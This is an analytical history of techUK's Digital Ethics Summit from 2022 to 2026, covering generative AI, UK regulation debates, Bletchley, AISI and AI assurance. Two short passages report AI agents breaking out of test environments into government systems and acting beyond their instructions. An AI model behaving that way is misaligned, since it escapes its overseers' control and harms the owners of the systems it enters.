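# techUK's Digital Ethics Summit and its turn to generative AI and AI safety, 2022 to 2026

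## The summit and how its programme changed after ChatGPT

techUK is the trade association of the UK technology industry. Every December since 2017 it has run a one-day conference, the Digital Ethics Summit, normally in London. Digital ethics is the study and practice of deciding how people ought to build and use data and digital technology, and the summit brings technology companies together with regulators, academics and campaigners to argue about it. On 30 November 2022, a week before the sixth summit, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code) familiar to the general public. AI had been on the summit's agenda from the start. Within a year it was nearly the whole agenda, and speakers have since argued mainly over how to regulate it and how to check that a given system deserves trust.

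Most of the record comes from techUK, which publishes a programme before each summit and a summary after it. Two trade-press reports, Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit* (2022) and *Digital Ethics Summit 2024*, give an outside view. Tarran (2023), in *AI and digital ethics in 2023*, covered the seventh summit for a site run by the Royal Statistical Society. The society helped techUK stage the first summit, so it is closer to the event than Computer Weekly is.

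### Who attends, who pays and which ministry sends a speaker

The 2022 event drew over 40 speakers and hundreds of guests, in person and online, according to techUK's own summary, *Digital Ethics Summit 2022* (2022). Speakers included the Information Commissioner (the UK's data protection regulator), philosophers, social scientists, and staff from firms such as BT and McKinsey's AI arm. Members attend free. Non-members also paid nothing in 2023, but techUK (2025) set a price of £150 plus VAT for them, with free places for public servants, charities, students and academics.

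Sponsors help fund the summit and supply part of its programme. Microsoft headed the list of sponsors that techUK (2023) published for the seventh summit, and a Microsoft lawyer gave the industry keynote. techUK's *Summit Round-Up* (2024) records that the company was headline sponsor again in 2024 and again supplied the industry keynote. The law firm Clifford Chance and the consultancy Sopra Steria have run breakout sessions under their own names. For 2025, techUK's *Summit Round-Up* (2025) lists no headline sponsor, only Clifford Chance at silver level and four speaking sponsors. The summit's partners are a separate group of academic and public-interest bodies, including the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. Some of the industry's sharpest critics come from these partners. However, techUK represents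 the companies under discussion, and its summaries of the summit need to be read with that in mind.

A technology minister usually speaks at the summit, though the 2023 agenda shows none, and the minister's department has changed over time. In 2022 it was the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over AI policy in February 2023 and sent ministers to the 2024 and 2025 summits. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The same changes turned the business department into the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026),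 the programme for the tenth summit, lists a DBIST official, Catherine Page.

The Cabinet Office now leads on AI policy, and DBIST has a share of it. Narayan (2026) signed a September letter to a parliamentary committee as Minister for Artificial Intelligence at the Cabinet Office, but both departments issued Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that the business department would handle AI adoption and emerging technologies while DCMS took the government's AI incubator, and warned that this split could leave nobody in control of the subject.

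### Principles first, then practice: 2017 to 2021

Sue Daley, who directs techUK's work on technology and innovation, recalled in *The fifth techUK Digital Ethics Summit* booking a room for seventy delegates for the first summit and then seeing more than three hundred people register. The summit aimed to give the UK a culture of digital ethics, and a reputation for it, that could lead the world. At the event, the government spoke about its new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity, said it would create the Ada Lovelace Institute. Panels were already discussing how to keep ethical foresight as the use of AI grew.

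According to Daley (2022) in *Digital Ethics Summit 2022*, people met in 2017 to write principles for responsible technology, "AI in particular". By 2022, they were meeting to see how far companies and public bodies were putting those principles into practice.

AI took up a modest part of those discussions. The programme for the fifth summit (techUK, 2021) included sessions on digital identity, police technology, internet shutdowns and digital twins, which are virtual copies of physical things such as bridges and engines. One panel asked whether politicians blame "mutant algorithms" for their own bad decisions, and another included science fiction authors. AI came up in a plenary on regulation and auditing, a conversation about whether ethics slows countries down in a global AI race, and a keynote on the carbon footprint of algorithms. A keynote on misinformation by Carl Miller of the think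 tank Demos covered deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio of real people). These subjects were already familiar by 2023, when AI took up more of the programme and people had a different kind of AI in mind.

### 7 December 2022: a week after ChatGPT

techUK had planned the sixth summit before ChatGPT existed in public, and it shows. The programme from techUK (2022) gives a whole breakout to keeping people safe in the metaverse, the immersive online worlds that technology companies were then promoting. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information and a regular at the summit, ended the day by announcing a research project on an ethical framework for future EU legislation on the metaverse.

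Only the last panel dealt with language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text and used to run chatbots. Its title was a question about whether people were "obsessed with sentience", the capacity to feel or have experiences. The panel's description mentions LaMDA, a conversational model from Google, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, but not ChatGPT. In techUK's summary, published on 20 December, ChatGPT was the main example for the same panel.

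techUK edited the agenda page after the event. The page lists the minister, Paul Scully, at DSIT, a department created two months later, while the December summary correctly places him at DCMS. The edits seem to have changed only job titles, since anyone updating the panel description would surely have added ChatGPT. The page is therefore decent evidence of what techUK thought worth discussing that autumn.

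techUK's summary records two views from the panel without saying who held which. One was that sentience is irrelevant and that talking about it feeds unhelpful hype. The other was that people are rather easily persuaded that a machine is sentient, as the number of people engaging with online bots suggests. These views are less opposed than they look. The first concerns what the machines are, and the second concerns what users believe about them, which can cause harm even if every such belief is false. The panellists agreed that tools like ChatGPT were improving fast enough to make the discussion more pressing, and that people would need help to verify where content came from.

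Elsewhere at the summit, ChatGPT hardly came up. A year later, Tarran found two mentions of it in notes from the day. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute was worried that OpenAI had released it straight to the public. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, saw a threat to the social contract because private firms train such systems on the public's data and take the profit.

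Both points belonged to a wider complaint about the industry, which techUK and Computer Weekly reported differently. Strait and Stilgoe sat on a plenary about learning from mistakes. In techUK's account, panellists asked who decides what counts as a mistake, regretted that firms have little incentive to share their failures, and noted that the industry does learn, for instance by reducing bias in algorithms, but gets little credit. Computer Weekly reported harsher criticism from the same speakers that day. Strait described a "culture problem" in which the rush to innovate leads to disregard for ethics, and teams throw ethical risks "over a wall" for someone else to handle. Public relations departments then promise so much that the public loses trust when the product falls short. Stilgoe called the hype an attempt to "privatise progress", and rejected the industry's habit of reading heavy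 use as a sign of trust, since people often have no real choice.

Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued in the session on regulation that engineers build what is technically possible without anyone first asking whether it is politically desirable. Kind added that surveys repeatedly find that people want more regulation, even if that means less innovation. Computer Weekly's report does not mention ChatGPT. The distrust it describes existed before generative AI became a mass product, so later speakers who worried about trust in chatbots were extending an older argument.

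### Counting the sessions

Session titles give a rough measure of the change. In 2022, one of the eight panels and breakouts, the sentience panel, had AI or language models in its title. Six of the eight sessions techUK advertised in advance for 2023 did. These counts leave out keynotes, fireside chats and short talks.

However, the advance list included only some of the sessions. The full agenda from techUK (2023) has ten panels and breakouts, seven of them with AI in their titles. It doesn't include one advertised session, on media reporting of AI. The same counting method can be used for the 2021 programme, techUK's (2024) programme for the eighth summit, and the 2026 programme. A second count that also includes sessions with AI in their descriptions is a useful check.

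| Summit | Panels and breakouts | AI or language models in the title | In the title or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| 2026 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

(The table omits 2025 because techUK's two write-ups of that day list different afternoon breakouts.)

The jump between 2022 and 2023 remains under any reasonable counting rule. Adding fireside chats would give two of twelve for 2021 and eight of eleven for 2023. Adding keynotes would raise the 2022 count slightly, since Elham Tabassi of the US standards agency NIST gave one on AI standards. In the 2026 row, titles understate the focus on AI, since only two of seven name it but every description is about it.

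Generative AI may not explain all of this change. Only one title in the table mentions it, the 2023 breakout on elections. Four of the seven AI titles that year concern regulation or international policy, and the government had given the organisers plenty to discuss by publishing a white paper on AI regulation in March and holding an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. But chatbots were part of the reason governments were so busy, as Tarran observed, so the two causes can't be separated from session titles alone. techUK's own description of the 2023 closing panel, however, attributes the year's "explosion of interest" to generative AI and large language models.

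Some of the older subjects stayed on the programme but now focused on AI. Public engagement became engagement about AI, and the session on jobs was about AI at work. The metaverse lost its own session but returned in 2024 in a breakout called "Ethics beyond AI". This counts as an AI title under the rule, although the breakout was meant to cover other subjects.

### Elections, fake media and artificial companions

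The summit first examined generative AI's effect on the public at length in a 2023 breakout on elections, run by IBM, a silver sponsor. National votes were due the following year in the UK, the US and other countries. Tarran reported that Hans-Petter Dalen of IBM called generative AI an "amplified" threat rather than a new one. Henry Parker of Logically.ai, a company that tracks disinformation, said the threat was amplified because a campaign that once took millions of dollars and a team of hundreds now needs far less of both. Parker called this change the "democratisation of disinformation".

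As a remedy, Dalen suggested that politicians watermark all their content at source and record it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, so that voters could confirm that a video really came from a candidate. This would do little about fakes that were not presented as official. Parker said that watermarking was only part of the answer and that one also has to look at how material spreads, which Logically.ai was using AI to analyse. The Information Commissioner had also raised authenticity that morning, opening his keynote by pointing out that a dictionary had just chosen "authentic" as its word of the year (Edwards, 2023, *John Edwards speaks at techUK Digital Ethics Summit 2023*).

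The inference from cheaper disinformation to more effective disinformation is weak, and Tarran's account of the panel has little on it. The following June, the Bennett School (2024) reported on a Cambridge event where the sociologist Ella McPherson said that research suggests propaganda has limited effects, and that good evidence that social media posts change how people vote was lacking. But McPherson thought the uncertainty itself slowly erodes support for democracy. If so, loud warnings about deepfakes may add to the harm.

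The 2024 summit returned to the subject with a panel on synthetic media, a broader term for content that software has generated or altered. The panel was billed as revisiting the elections discussion, but techUK's round-up included no finding on whether AI fakes had affected that year's votes. It cited research by Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which a third of respondents were confident that they could spot false information, a third were unsure and a third were "completely uncertain". techUK gave no sample size and did not explain how the last two groups differ. The question was also about confidence, and confident people may still be easy to fool. Panellists agreed that media literacy alone can't solve the problem once synthetic content looks the same as the real thing, a conclusion that does not depend on Ofcom's figures. They still wanted schools to teach media literacy earlier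 and adults to be taught it too.

Generative AI also made it harder to apply principles that the summit had treated as settled. Leanne Allen, head of AI at KPMG in the UK, gave the example of explainability, the principle that someone should be able to say why a system produced a given result. Computer Weekly reported from the same summit that Allen called this "fundamentally difficult" with generative models. Allen's view was that the principle still stands, but organisations need much more guidance on what it requires.

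By 2025 attention had moved from the content people see to companion AI, meaning chatbots that people use as a friend or partner. techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025) records panellists saying that the law does not cover companion AI adequately despite serious psychological risks, and speakers in the same session warning against rushed legislation. These views can both be true, but techUK's summary doesn't explain how long users should wait for better legal protection.

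Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who works on testing AI systems, spoke by video link about how the harm arises, returning to "moral outsourcing", an idea from a 2018 TED talk. When people say that AI diagnoses disease or replaces teachers, they credit the software with intentions and leave out the people who designed, sold or bought it. Engineers can then say they were "just doing their job". Chowdhury argued that the results were now visible in parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments to something that cannot return them) and in what is popularly called AI psychosis, as users come to believe that a chatbot is alive and has free will. In Chowdhury's view, the chatbot only mimics these qualities, and does so because of design decisions.

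The second view from the 2022 sentience panel reappears here, now with practical consequences. The weakest part of the argument is Chowdhury's claim that AI does only what humans have designed it to do. Developers train a generative model on data rather than writing its answers, so it can produce things that nobody intended or foresaw. The claim is stronger as a claim about responsibility. Even when a company cannot predict a particular reply, it chooses whether its chatbot speaks like a friend and whether to release it before anyone has studied the effect on lonely users.

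Chowdhury proposed widening the group of people who test these systems. Because anyone can type a question into a chatbot, people with no programming skills can now draw on their own experience to look for failures. Chowdhury said it matters who does the testing because whoever defines the evaluation decides what counts as success, and current benchmarks give more weight to technical capability than to effects on society. techUK listed the legal problems of companion AI among its priorities for 2026. In the programme for the summit that followed, AI's effect on relationships shared a single panel with jobs and the environment.

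## The white paper, Bletchley and the dispute over what to regulate

Much of techUK's December 2023 summit was about that year's white paper and the talks at Bletchley Park. The white paper set out the government's plan to leave AI to existing regulators. At Bletchley, governments and AI companies talked mostly about dangers from the most advanced models, which no existing regulator was responsible for managing. Speakers at techUK's summit disagreed about both, and three years later ministers and MPs were still arguing over whether Britain needs an AI law.

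### How the white paper works

The law firm Macfarlanes, in *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation*, listed the five principles that the government published on 29 March 2023. In plain terms they are:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably, and the people running it should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and roughly how it reaches its results.
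- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- Accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should answer for the system.
- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision.

None of these principles is law. The government asked existing regulators to work out what the principles mean in their own sectors, using their current powers. It proposed neither a new AI regulator nor a lead regulator among the existing ones, according to JD Supra's *The UK's approach to AI*. The law firm Wiggin noted that ministers proposed no new law at first, but might later legislate to make regulators consider the principles.

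If a company uses AI to sift job applications, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can ask how the company handles applicants' data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can ask whether the system discriminates against women. A central government team is responsible for keeping the two regulators' interpretations of "fairness" compatible. The government also hoped companies could use AI assurance, which means testing systems and reporting the results, to show that they were following the principles.

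The main argument for this design is that risk depends on use. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 that using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). techUK agreed, and its witness at the same hearing, Katherine Holden, called the white paper proportionate. But Holden also said that the UK has more than 95 regulators, that some had not thought about AI, and that the plan needed extra funding to work. Holden also worried that regulators would define "high risk" in different ways.

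### What Bletchley produced

The AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the world needs a joint effort to study and reduce the risks of frontier AI if it is to gain the benefits. The United States and China both signed. techUK's *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) adds that South Korea and France would host the next meetings, and that leading governments and companies agreed a plan for testing models before and after release.

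The declaration imposed no binding duties. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the event in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. But he found both the declaration and the agreement with companies, which only some Western governments had joined, "relatively thin on detail".

The most durable result was probably the AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute. The government turned its temporary taskforce on frontier AI into this permanent body to evaluate frontier models, research safety and share its findings with other governments, companies and civil society. The government also tripled its investment in research supercomputers, to £300 million. AISI had the AI expertise that Britain's many regulators largely lacked, but ministers did not give it legal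 powers like theirs. It cannot legally demand a model from a company, so its work depends on developers agreeing to cooperate.

### Was there a gap in the law?

techUK's summit met five weeks later, on 6 December. The ICO published the keynote by John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, and Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit 2023* is the main record of the arguments around it.

Edwards said that there was "no regulatory lacuna", or gap. That spring, Computing's *UK aims for 'agile' AI regulation* had quoted Jacob Gatley, a solicitor at BDB Pitmans, who saw a "fundamental regulatory lacuna" in how regulators would monitor AI and whether they had the money and legal backing to do it.

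Edwards (2023) argues that the ICO can act under existing law at any stage, from the training of a model to the app on someone's phone. AI developers handle personal data, and so do the companies that put their models into products, so data protection law applies to both.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed, citing the institute's finding that "large swathes" of the economy are unregulated or only partly regulated. Strait added that the ICO and the EHRC have powers to investigate but have historically not used them, because they lack capacity and resources and because the government opposed enforcement.

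My AI, a generative chatbot that Snap added to its Snapchat app in 2023, is a good test of both claims. That October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning, over concerns that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks, including those to children. The case was still open when Edwards spoke. In May 2024 the ICO announced that it had closed the case without enforcement action because Snap had since produced a risk assessment that complied with the law.

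This supports Edwards on data protection. The ICO applied an old law to a new kind of product within a year, and the company redid its assessment. The case also suggests that Strait was too hard on the ICO's record. However, it was about whether Snap had assessed privacy risks, and it did not settle whether the chatbot gave teenagers accurate or safe advice, which many parents would want a regulator to check. The notice also went to Snap, not to OpenAI, whose technology the chatbot ran on. Michael Birtwistle, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, had told the Lords committee that few regulators can reach the developers of general-purpose models, because the white paper is mainly about how people use AI rather than how companies build it.

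The ICO's reach was uncertain that winter even in data protection. Edwards told the audience that a tribunal had ruled against the ICO over its £7.5 million fine of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. The tribunal held that Clearview fell outside UK data protection law. A higher tribunal sided with the ICO in October 2025.

The government later moved some way towards Strait's position. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that AI "is already regulated in the UK", and said in the same answer that the government would look at what more it could do about the risks of chatbots. This suggests that existing law did not cover those risks well.

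### Was it too soon to legislate?

The government argued that it should wait to legislate because it did not yet understand the technology well enough to write good law. Lizzie Greenhalgh, head of AI regulation at DSIT, argued that the past year had proved the value of an adaptable approach. She said generative AI had advanced quickly and the government had been "able to move with the technology". She called the white paper an early step and accepted that the work was unfinished.

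Strait saw a contradiction in the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling AI one of the most dangerous technologies while saying that it was too soon to regulate it. Strait rejected the idea that nobody knew enough to act. Generative AI had brought an "extreme expansion" in sexual images of people who had not consented, and people had predicted this as early as 2017, when Strait worked at the AI company DeepMind. Strait expected no regulation before 2025.

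Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, thought the government saw regulation as "the enemy of innovation". He said Britain had fallen behind the United States and the EU. He also wanted some rules that apply across all sectors, since the existing regulators do not cover every sector.

Greenhalgh's evidence shows little, because a policy that places no duties on companies has little that can go out of date, and staying current doesn't show that it reduced harm. Clement-Jones's comparison was also weak. The American measure was an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the EU had not finished its AI Act when Clement-Jones spoke. Strait's example of sexual images is stronger because it does not depend on predicting what AI will do next. Parliament could have banned the practice without defining AI.

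Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, cared less about when a law would come than about whether anything happened in the meantime. Shah thought the white paper's flexible structure was helpful, but said that Britain has always had trouble putting its policies into practice. Ministers had said so little about the white paper at Bletchley that Shah suspected the government "had almost lost confidence in its own approach". Shah saw misinformation, privacy, bias, financial trading and jobs in transport as different problems, and thought somebody had to start on the details of each.

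### Frontier risk or present harms

Clement-Jones also questioned Bletchley's choice of subject. He said bias and misinformation were "in front of our very eyes" and nobody had to "wait for the apocalypse" before regulating. This is a good argument for acting on present harms, but it doesn't show that frontier risks should come second, since a government can in principle work on both.

Camille Ford, who researches global governance at the Centre for European Policy Studies, had a more developed objection. Bletchley had treated safety mainly as the prevention of catastrophe by technical means. More summits were coming, and each would build on the last, so Ford expected this narrow idea of safety to stick. Ford wanted a socio-technical approach, which treats an AI system as a product of people and institutions as well as of code. Safety would then include AI's effect on the environment, the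 working conditions of the people who label its training data, and the way companies collect that data. Ford took this from a paper by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, *AI safety on whose terms?*

Martin's account of Bletchley suggests that the two priorities do compete, because governments have limited time and staff. A decade or two ago they worried in good faith about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft and disruption. Martin also set out the opposing case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had been arguing before the summit that developers were deliberately trying to build something cleverer than people, that they looked likely to succeed, and that the result could be human extinction. If Russell is right, waiting for evidence of harm is a bad plan, because there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

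Ford objected to designing technical fixes for "risks that don't exist yet", but events have weakened that part of the argument. Three years later, MPs reported in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. These incidents are well short of extinction, but they show that some of the risks that sounded speculative in 2023 have now occurred.

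Shah shared the doubts about speculative risks but thought Bletchley had succeeded "in its own terms" because it brought Western powers and China together. Most AI developers are American or Chinese, so Shah saw a useful role for Britain as a convener. Martin similarly argued that leaving China out would not have slowed its work on AI, and that rules made without China would hardly be global.

Many people at Bletchley had also wanted an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Strait objected that the IPCC had turned a regulatory problem into a research problem, and that thirty years of research had not solved it. This is a little unfair to the IPCC, whose job does not include cutting emissions. But Strait had good reason to worry that governments would use research as an excuse to wait, because British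 ministers were already citing their need to understand AI better as the reason for not legislating.

### Who gets a say

Several speakers complained that rich countries were running the discussion. Zeynep Engin, who directs the Data for Policy forum, warned that if AI governance simply develops wherever the technology companies are, it will exclude a large part of the world's population. On recent visits to Africa, Engin had met people who felt they had "no efficient platforms" for international representation. Some of their needs were more basic than AI policy, such as enough electricity to run the systems. Ford saw a risk that forums of "wealthy, like-minded nations" would become permanent institutions before other countries had much part in them.

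Bletchley's results partly support this. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the declaration, but the main item for poorer countries in techUK's list was an £80 million programme of AI projects, beginning in Africa. Funding projects in a country doesn't give it any influence over the rules.

Another session was about who gets a say within Britain. The campaign group Connected by Data had run a People's Panel for AI, in which members of the public, most of them not especially tech-savvy, learned about AI and discussed it together. Janet Wiegold, a panel member, suggested placing a team of ordinary citizens in AISI so that it would listen to different public concerns. Tim Davies, the group's director of research and practice, said that officials and companies often dismiss or even fear public engagement, partly because the public lacks expertise, but that the panel had shown how quickly people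 can learn.

Davies and Wiegold were an organiser and a participant, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the panel worked. People who can discuss AI with confidence may still be unable to judge a technical evaluation, but a citizens' team could usefully help decide which harms AISI tests for. Chowdhury's point in 2025 that whoever defines an evaluation decides what counts as success is a good argument for letting it do so. AISI has instead grown as a body of experts. Narayan (2026) described it in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* as a team of more than 100 technical specialists.

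### The promise of an AI bill

In February 2024 the Conservative government published its response to the consultation on its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and kept the sector-by-sector approach. It also gave regulators £10 million to build up their expertise, or about £105,000 each if split evenly among 95 of them. Ministers now accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once it understood the risks better, and suggested new duties might fall on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

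Labour won the general election that July and seemed ready to go further. At the December 2024 summit, according to techUK, the minister Feryal Clark said that upcoming legislation would promote the responsible development of powerful AI models. DSIT told a later panel that the law would target only the most powerful models and that existing rules would continue to cover everything else. techUK's summary makes the promise sound firmer than it was. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, ministers had promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and had not named an AI bill.

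No such bill followed. In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of one, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Two weeks later the technology secretary told lawmakers not to expect an overarching AI bill in the next session of Parliament, according to Hersey's *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (2025). In February 2026 Lord Chris Holmes, who wants an AI bill, complained in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that the government had not produced even a draft or a consultation paper. In July 2026 another minister told the Lords that context-specific regulation was still the best approach, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

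Ministers did act on narrower harms. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to new offences covering AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. In an October speech, Narayan also took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, a harm Strait complained about in 2023. The government had promised a law on the most powerful models and left present harms to existing regulators. Instead, it legislated on some of those harms and relied on voluntary cooperation for the most powerful models.

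Pressure for a frontier law grew during 2026, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Narayan warned of serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions and said the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks. Narayan announced no AI bill, but said the government would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords and protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water.

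On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand AI cyber incidents and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company uses an AI model, Smith argued, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions, wherever the developer was based. Even on Smith's reading, these powers depend on a developer's link to an essential service, so the amendment is narrower than a general law on frontier AI.

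On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The MPs listed ten gaps, including no statutory power to access models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment. They praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. Their suggestions included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

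The UK still had no AI bill when techUK held its tenth summit on 2 December 2026. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for one. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported his view that domestic legislation cannot slow the most advanced AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also opposed a legal duty to test frontier models independently before release, and said that Britain could lose access to them if it regulated. Officials reportedly fear that a new regulator would cause AISI to lose its early access to American models. If they are right, the voluntary arrangement that the committee sees as a weakness is also hard to replace.

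There is some evidence on how much a law might reduce Britain's access to AI models. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The EU has a broad AI Act and Britain does not, so even if the Act explains the whole difference, it affected about four releases in every hundred. A law might affect more releases in Britain, since companies may be readier to skip a smaller market. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, maintained that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

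## AI assurance and whether it can work without regulation

Britain has no general AI law, so ministers have turned mainly to AI assurance to give people evidence that an AI system deserves trust. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), this covers measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The system's developer or the company using it can do this work itself or pay an outside firm. Speakers at techUK's summit have disagreed about how much such checks are worth when no regulator has set the standard a system must meet.

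### What a buyer learns from a test, an audit or a certificate

A standard is a published, agreed way of doing or measuring something. Testing means running the system and recording what it does. In an audit, an independent person examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. A certificate is an outside body's formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. UKAS, the national accreditation service, can assess whether certifying bodies are competent and impartial.

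Suppose a company wants to buy an AI tool that sifts CVs, and the supplier offers four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence from the supplier | What the buyer learns | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that it follows ISO/IEC TR 24027, international guidance on bias in AI | Which methods the supplier says it uses to look for bias | Whether it used them properly, and what it found |
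| Results of a bias test | How the tool treated different groups in the test data | Whether the buyer's own applicants are similar, and how big a gap is too big |
| A report from an outside auditor | What an independent person made of the tool or the supplier's procedures | Anything the supplier kept from the auditor |
| A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation | That the supplier has proper procedures for managing AI | Whether this particular tool is accurate or fair |

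Two honest testers can do their sums correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. In a hypothetical case, 500 men and 500 women apply, of whom 200 men and 160 women are qualified. The tool picks 150 men and 120 women, all of them qualified. A tester who compares the share of all applicants picked will report a gap, because the rate is 30% for men and 24% for women. A tester who compares the share of qualified applicants picked will report equal treatment, because the rate is 75% for both. Somebody has to decide which measure to use and who counts as qualified.

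The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Industry temperature check* (2022) found that recruitment firms often buy AI tools with little expertise of their own and may assume that the supplier has done the necessary checks. Many didn't know that they might have to monitor a tool after buying it. Computer Weekly reported a similar concern from Leanne Allen of KPMG at the 2024 summit, who said that most organisations buy AI rather than build it and rely on a contract for evidence that the seller has met ethical standards.

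### From a survey of barriers to a profession

The minister Paul Scully launched the centre's report at the 2022 summit. The centre, a government unit, had spent a year asking companies what kept them from checking their AI, through roundtables, interviews, a survey and a symposium held with techUK. Respondents in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles all named a lack of skills among their most pressing barriers. Many participants preferred outside firms to do the checking, since outsiders are impartial, but they doubted that those firms were consistent and wanted some way to recognise the good ones.

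Janil Puthucheary, a Singaporean minister, described AI Verify, a testing framework that Singapore had developed with industry so that companies could demonstrate responsible use of AI. techUK called it the first of its kind in the world. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot to help develop common methods for testing real generative AI applications, pairing assurance firms with organisations that use them.

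The programme for the 2023 summit described assurance as an "enabler" of the white paper. Two months later the centre, by then renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, published an introductory guide to support the white paper, according to its *How the 'Introduction to AI assurance' guide is supporting government's innovative approach* (2024). UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes AI assurance toolkit and techniques* reports that the guide asks organisations to evaluate a system against agreed benchmarks from standards and regulators. This step is difficult because it assumes that such benchmarks exist.

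According to techUK, the minister Feryal Clark promoted AI Management Essentials (AIME) to the 2024 summit as a tool to help small firms use AI ethically. AIME was a draft questionnaire that companies would use to assess their own procedures rather than the AI itself. DSIT was considering whether to make suppliers complete it before selling AI to the government.

In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would neither publish a final version of AIME nor require the tool in procurement, and that it planned simpler guidance for small firms instead. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) reports that the 65 consultation responses were mostly favourable, but that some respondents found the language too technical for small firms and others said the answers would need auditing. Losing the procurement requirement probably mattered more than losing the tool itself. Respondents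 overwhelmingly thought the requirement would give suppliers a strong incentive to manage AI well, and the government could have created that incentive without passing an AI law.

The roadmap followed in September 2025, and the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promoted it at that year's summit. The government admitted in the roadmap that the quality of the assurance on sale was unclear. No UKAS-accredited body issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. The government also cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

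The government considered supporting one of three remedies: certificates for individual professionals, certificates for particular methods such as a bias audit, or accreditation for whole firms. It chose to start with the professionals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Best practice was still emerging, and certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus that did not exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under one international scheme for cybersecurity products, it took an average of six months to a year.

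This was a sensible choice, but it leaves the buyer of the CV tool with much of the original problem. Although a professional code can forbid an auditor to hide a bad result, it can't settle which of the two measures of fairness the auditor should use to decide whether a result is bad.

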